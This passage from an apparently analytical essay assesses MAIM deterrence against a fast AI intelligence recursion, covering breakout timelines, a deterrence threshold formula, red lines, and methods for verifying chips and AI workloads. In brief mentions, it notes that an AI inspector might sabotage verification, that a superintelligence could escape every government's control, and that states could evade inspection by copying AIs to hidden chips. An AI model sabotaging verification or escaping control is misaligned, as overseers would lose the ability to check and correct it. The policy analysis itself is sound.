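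| Unprepared | 6 weeks | 4 weeks | 4 weeks | 14 weeks | 12 weeks to spare | 9 weeks late |
| Prepared | 1 week | 1 week | 1 week | 3 weeks | 23 weeks to spare | 2 weeks to spare |

In the five-week case, the breakout would be over before the unprepared rival had detected anything, so being bolder or better armed would not save it. A rival would also have to prepare in advance. Stuxnet took years to develop, and a state that started such work after detecting a recursion would have no hope of finishing in four weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja consider this less of a problem, because military cyber forces routinely prepare attacks on rivals' technology.

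Sabotage that only delays the project can still help if it starts early. Suppose the unprepared rival begins mild sabotage on suspicion alone, one week into the five-week breakout, and slows the project to a quarter of its speed. The remaining four weeks of work then take 16, so the breakout lasts 17 weeks and the 14-week response arrives in time. If the sabotage begins after three weeks, the remaining two weeks of work take eight, and the breakout ends in week 11, before the rival is ready.

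Delay can also shrink the leader's advantage, which is one answer to Mowshowitz's question about what a few months would achieve. If China is seven months behind and its project continues undisturbed, a six-month delay to the American project closes most of the gap. If both countries sabotage each other, as in Abecassis's exercises, the gap may not change. He also doubts that the prospect of delay alone would deter a state that hopes for world dominance.

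The prepared rival runs a different risk, that of attacking harmless projects, because its analysts get one week to check what the others check for six. Suppose they investigate ten suspicious projects, one of which is a real recursion. If after a week they correctly identify it but also mistake three others for recursions, three of the rival's four attacks would hit harmless projects. In a 26-week breakout, the rival could use some of its 23 spare weeks to catch these errors. But it can't tell at the start whether it has 26 weeks or five, and if it assumes five to be safe, it gives up the time it would need to catch them.

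## What can be changed if the time is too short

Rivals that might respond too late can still deter a state from racing, because a threat can work before anyone carries it out. A government considering an intelligence recursion doesn't know how long the recursion will last or how soon rivals will notice. It may hold back if rivals are likely enough to stop the recursion.

### How likely interception has to be

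Let *G* be what a state gains if its bid for dominance succeeds and *L* what it loses if its rivals stop it, both compared with not racing at all. Let *p* be the chance, in that state's own estimate, that they do stop it. On average the bid is worth (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*, which is negative when

*p* > *G* / (*G* + *L*)

If *G* and *L* are both 100, the threat deters once *p* exceeds 50%. If *L* falls to 25, the threshold rises to 80%. If *L* is zero, the state risks nothing by trying, and only certain interception would deter it.

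Suppose a government thinks its recursion has a 70% chance of lasting 26 weeks and a 30% chance of lasting five, and expects its rivals to need 14 weeks to respond. If their sabotage always works when it comes in time, *p* is 70%. That is enough to deter the government when *L* is 100, even though the rivals would be too late 30% of the time, but not when *L* is 25. Defenders of MAIM therefore don't have to show that rivals would always act in time, but the less likely rivals are to do so, the more the government must lose if its bid fails.

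The rule assumes that a government chooses the option with the best average outcome. Abecassis, writing for MIRI, notes that states are often risk-averse, so a high chance of losing a huge investment might deter them even when racing has the better average outcome. He adds that fear of a rival winning could instead push leaders to race.

How well off a state is if it doesn't race also depends on its rivals. *Against racing to AGI* describes advocates of racing as believing that each side does best if it races alone and worst if it holds back while the other races. A state in that worst position is already falling behind, so it would lose little more from a failed bid. China would therefore weaken its own threat if it sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own. Delaney thinks a China worried enough to attack would probably accept limits on its own AI in exchange for an American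 slowdown.

Fear of a runaway AI may not add much to *L* either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares a mathematical model of the AI race with a nuclear standoff. In the standoff, a state that waits survives, so the more destructive a war would be, the less attractive a first strike becomes. In the modeled AI race, waiting does not reduce the chance of a global catastrophe, so the size of the catastrophe does not affect the decision. This conclusion seems right if the other side will race regardless. But if each side could confirm that the other was holding back, waiting would make both safer, and the danger would be a reason not to race.

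### What a failed bid costs

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, the RAND commentary on MAIM, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object that a state loses essentially as much by halting its AI development as by suffering a maiming attack, because it loses the program either way. In the terms above, *L* is close to zero, and MAIM would need interception to be certain, which no rival could guarantee in a fast recursion.

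The objection is strongest when the attack is covert sabotage that spoils a training run but leaves the chips intact. It is weaker when the attack destroys datacenters, because a state that had held back would still have its datacenters and the commercial services they run. MAIM also requires states to give up only a recursion, which is much less than giving up AI development. So the loss *L* is probably above zero, but it is smallest for the mildest attacks, which rivals would be most willing to carry out.

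Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM is useful even against a state that races at all costs. Its rivals would interfere in escalating steps, and by tying the worst threats to the riskiest methods, such as an intelligence recursion, they would push it towards safer ones. The racing state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would leave less for research. If it protected the project while refusing to negotiate or open its facilities, its rivals would know its intentions and could justify escalating further. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any state expecting all this would race.

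Much of this reply assumes that the contest lasts long enough for several rounds of pressure. The point about protection holds up better in a fast recursion, because the racing state would have to start building early. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) estimate that an underground datacenter could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one. Rivals could treat the digging as a warning years before any recursion began. They want states to agree not to build such fortifications, much as the superpowers limited their missile defenses in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Better defenses against hackers would be harder for rivals to see.

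Rivals could also try to make up for slow detection by raising *L* directly, with threats unrelated to AI. If that took *L* from 25 to 100, the threshold would fall from 80% to 50%. But Abecassis warns that this turns denial into punishment, with a much higher risk of uncontrolled escalation. The racing state might also doubt the threat. If it saw only a one-in-five chance that its rivals would impose the extra 75, *L* would rise to just 40 and the threshold would fall only to about 71%.

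### Earlier red lines and the charge of circularity

Hendrycks and Khoja, who defend MAIM, also write that if a fast recursion turns out to be too close to superintelligence to serve as a red line, MAIM's proposed transparency measures could help states commit to earlier lines with wider safety margins. If the recursion leaves five weeks to respond and a rival needs 14, the rival would need a line that the project crosses at least nine weeks before the recursion begins. The rival would also have to act once the project crossed that line, without waiting to see whether a recursion followed.

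Abecassis thinks MAIM's route to transparency is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues say states can use the threat of a maiming attack to demand inspections. But if a state needs inspections to tell whether its rival has crossed the line for an attack, it can't make that threat to get them. The only way out he sees is to threaten assets with no clear link to dangerous AI. He calls this unprecedented, expects states to resist it as blackmail, and thinks any transparency won this way would need the utmost scrutiny.

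Espionage is the most promising option. A threat needs only some chance of detection, which spies can provide without the other side's consent. Rough intelligence could support a modest threat, which could secure limited inspections, which would make the next threat more credible. A state that isn't racing also has its own reason to let inspectors in, which is to keep a nervous rival from attacking datacenters that only run consumer services. This reason is strongest when the rival is prone to mistakes.

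The method's drawback is that states have to leave their projects open to spies. Barnett and Scher note that security would have to be strong enough to keep AI out of the hands of non-state groups but weak enough for rival states to see each other's progress and sabotage it. Delaney lists forgoing the highest level of cybersecurity among the policies that follow from preferring MAIM to an American race. A government might well refuse to leave its most valuable technology less protected.

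Ambiguous red lines help less, because a state would still have to detect that a recursion was under way. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that American generals have left it unclear which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, and that no rival has taken down the American power grid to find out. Vague words such as "reasonable" also work in law. But a country knows at once when its power grid fails, just as NATO sees an aircraft enter its airspace.

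Gradual escalation has a similar limit. Delaney argues that China could show where its red lines are by starting with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage, which would leave time to negotiate before a war. China could use the same steps to press for inspections. But it would need some evidence to start, and in a five-week breakout it would have no time to repeat the demand. Espionage and early pressure can probably provide that evidence if the red line is something easy to observe, such as a large construction project, but they are much less likely to if it is the start of a recursion.

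### Which line to draw

| Red line | Margin it adds | How rivals could check it | Ordinary use it would catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A capability threshold, such as AI that outperforms the best programmers | Perhaps months | Tests of unreleased models, with the developer's help | General coding and research tools |
| A large concentration of computing power | Construction time for new sites, none for existing ones | Satellites, power records, chip sales, inspections | Cloud computing and consumer AI, unless inspectors can tell uses apart |
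| Production of advanced AI chips | Possibly years, but only for chips not yet made | Monitoring of a few factories and suppliers | Almost everything that needs new AI chips |

A capability threshold comes closest to what rivals fear. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's median forecast, the superhuman coder arrives about four months before the recursion starts, so a threshold at the superhuman coder would give even the rival that needs 14 weeks enough time. But a foreign government would have to test models that the developer has not released. The threshold would also cover some of the most useful commercial AI, because AI improves at programming and AI research together.

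Abecassis prefers to draw lines at chip fabrication or the concentration of computing power. He accepts that these would forestall advanced AI and delay some of its benefits. Proposals differ widely on where to limit computing. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four that limit training runs. The strictest would ban runs starting at 10²⁴ calculations, a thousandth of the level in the two most permissive. It would also have any cluster with the power of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, monitored.

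Chip production is the easiest of the three to watch. TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten think that secret factories for frontier chips are infeasible today and will probably remain so in the coming years. But the world already has about 20 million frontier AI chips, and a country with enough of them for a recursion could break out without crossing any red line on chip production. Controls on new chips therefore have to come with checks on how states use existing ones.

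An earlier red line also makes an attack harder to justify. A project that has only started to build a datacenter is unlikely to be close to success, and few leaders would risk a war over it. Early lines therefore suit milder responses, such as sanctions or a demand for inspection. These are slow, so the time gained by drawing the line earlier has to be long enough for them to work.

### What inspectors could verify in 2026

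Koopmanschap and Barten divide the work into tracking new chips, finding hidden ones and making sure known ones are used within the rules. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as violations need less computing power.

Satellites can usually find facilities with the computing power of 10,000 H100s or more, which use at least about 10 megawatts and need conspicuous cooling equipment. A facility with the power of 1,000 H100s has cooling equipment that looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and one with the power of 100 fits in a 12-meter container. In one open-source test, a classifier found every datacenter above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. The 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. Deliberate concealment makes the search harder, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't fully rule out hidden sites equivalent to even 100,000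 H100s.

Sales records help limit how many chips could be hidden. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the roughly 20 million chips to their owners, and Koopmanschap and Barten think that closer tracing would leave about a million unexplained. That is still a worrying number, but it is only about 5% of the total, presumably spread among many owners. If experiments are the bottleneck, a secret recursion on a small share of the world's chips would be slower than an open one, which gives rivals more time to find it.

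Researchers are trying to confirm that the chips in known datacenters do only what their owners have declared. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tries to do this by measuring the electric current that chips draw, and its test data include training hidden among work declared as serving models to users. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses how a cluster's owner could prove to an auditor that the cluster ran nothing undeclared. It does not cover undeclared chips or whether the declared work is allowed. The second gap matters because the owner might declare an intelligence recursion as ordinary software development.

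An inspector would then have to look at the research itself. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) catalogs 28 possible measures, from rewards for whistleblowers to full-time auditors inside AI companies, and says some are not ready to use. Small experiments are the hardest to police. About half of the algorithmic innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed less computing power than eight H100s provide, and Scher knows of no reliable way to find every cluster of that size. But ideas that work in small experiments often fail at scale, so researchers eventually need larger clusters, which are easier to detect.

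An automated project is harder to inspect because it has fewer employees who might leak information, and Scher notes that AI researchers are easy to copy and harder to detect than human ones. But close surveillance of AIs raises fewer legal and moral objections than surveillance of people. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could read a project's code on site and report only whether it complies, so that no human learns its secrets. Both sides would have to trust the inspector, and Scher warns that someone might trick it or that it might sabotage the verification.

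If these methods worked, they would shorten the response time more than better spies could. Inspectors with continuous access might notice a forbidden recursion within days. Hendrycks and colleagues also propose joint off-switches, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from a single point. Detecting and disabling a project could then take days instead of weeks, and most of the response time would go to leaders' decisions. The host government could still expel the inspectors, but that would be a clear warning. Present methods fall well short of this, and they depend on a level of access that no AI power has granted its rivals.

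### Strategies that do not depend on timely sabotage

States can also try to make a successful bid less valuable. If *L* is 25 and better defenses reduce *G* from 100 to 25, the chance of interception needed to deter a bid falls from 80% to 50%, even though rivals act no faster. Several RAND researchers favor strategies that could have this effect.

Mazarr calls his version "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other's progress closely and keep investing so that neither falls decisively behind. Most importantly, they would make their societies and AI infrastructure hard to cripple by dispersing, concealing and hardening them. He wants each side to be able to retaliate whatever happens, an ability he regards as the real source of peace in the Cold War.

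Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise recommend a more resilient AI sector and the means to counter an adversary's fast-changing AI-enabled weapons. They want the United States to avoid disaster whatever course the AI race takes, rather than aiming to win the race or slow it down. A July 2026 report from RAND adds that a country that loses the race to advanced AI could still pull ahead later if it is somewhat better at managing risks and recovering from AI-caused disruption.

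These strategies don't depend on anyone detecting a recursion in its first weeks. If they keep nuclear forces and essential services working, they also lengthen the time it takes to turn superintelligence into a decisive advantage. They are much weaker against a loss of control, since a state hardened against a rival's weapons may not be safe from a superintelligence that no government controls. Mazarr's plan includes work on AI alignment and control, but its promise not to attack would rule out stopping a reckless project by force. The plan also conflicts directly with MAIM, because it would harden datacenters against the attacks that MAIM relies on threatening. A government would have to choose between them, or at least decide which projects to protect.

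Hendrycks and colleagues also describe how the MAIM standoff might end. They hope economic growth and better relations will eventually allow several states to supervise a slow recursion, after agreeing on how to share the benefits. They want the risk to be very low, and recall that the Manhattan Project physicist Arthur Compton put the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. They also say that meaningful human inspection would greatly slow a recursion.

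A joint project supervised by the participating states could lengthen the breakout time by limiting the pace of the recursion. At twice today's pace, for example, five years of progress would take two and a half years. The states would see each stage and could stop before the next. But they would also have created AIs able to run a recursion without them. A state that copied these AIs to hidden chips could start from almost the same point as the joint project and avoid inspections, so the states would need a reliable way to find such chips before starting the project.
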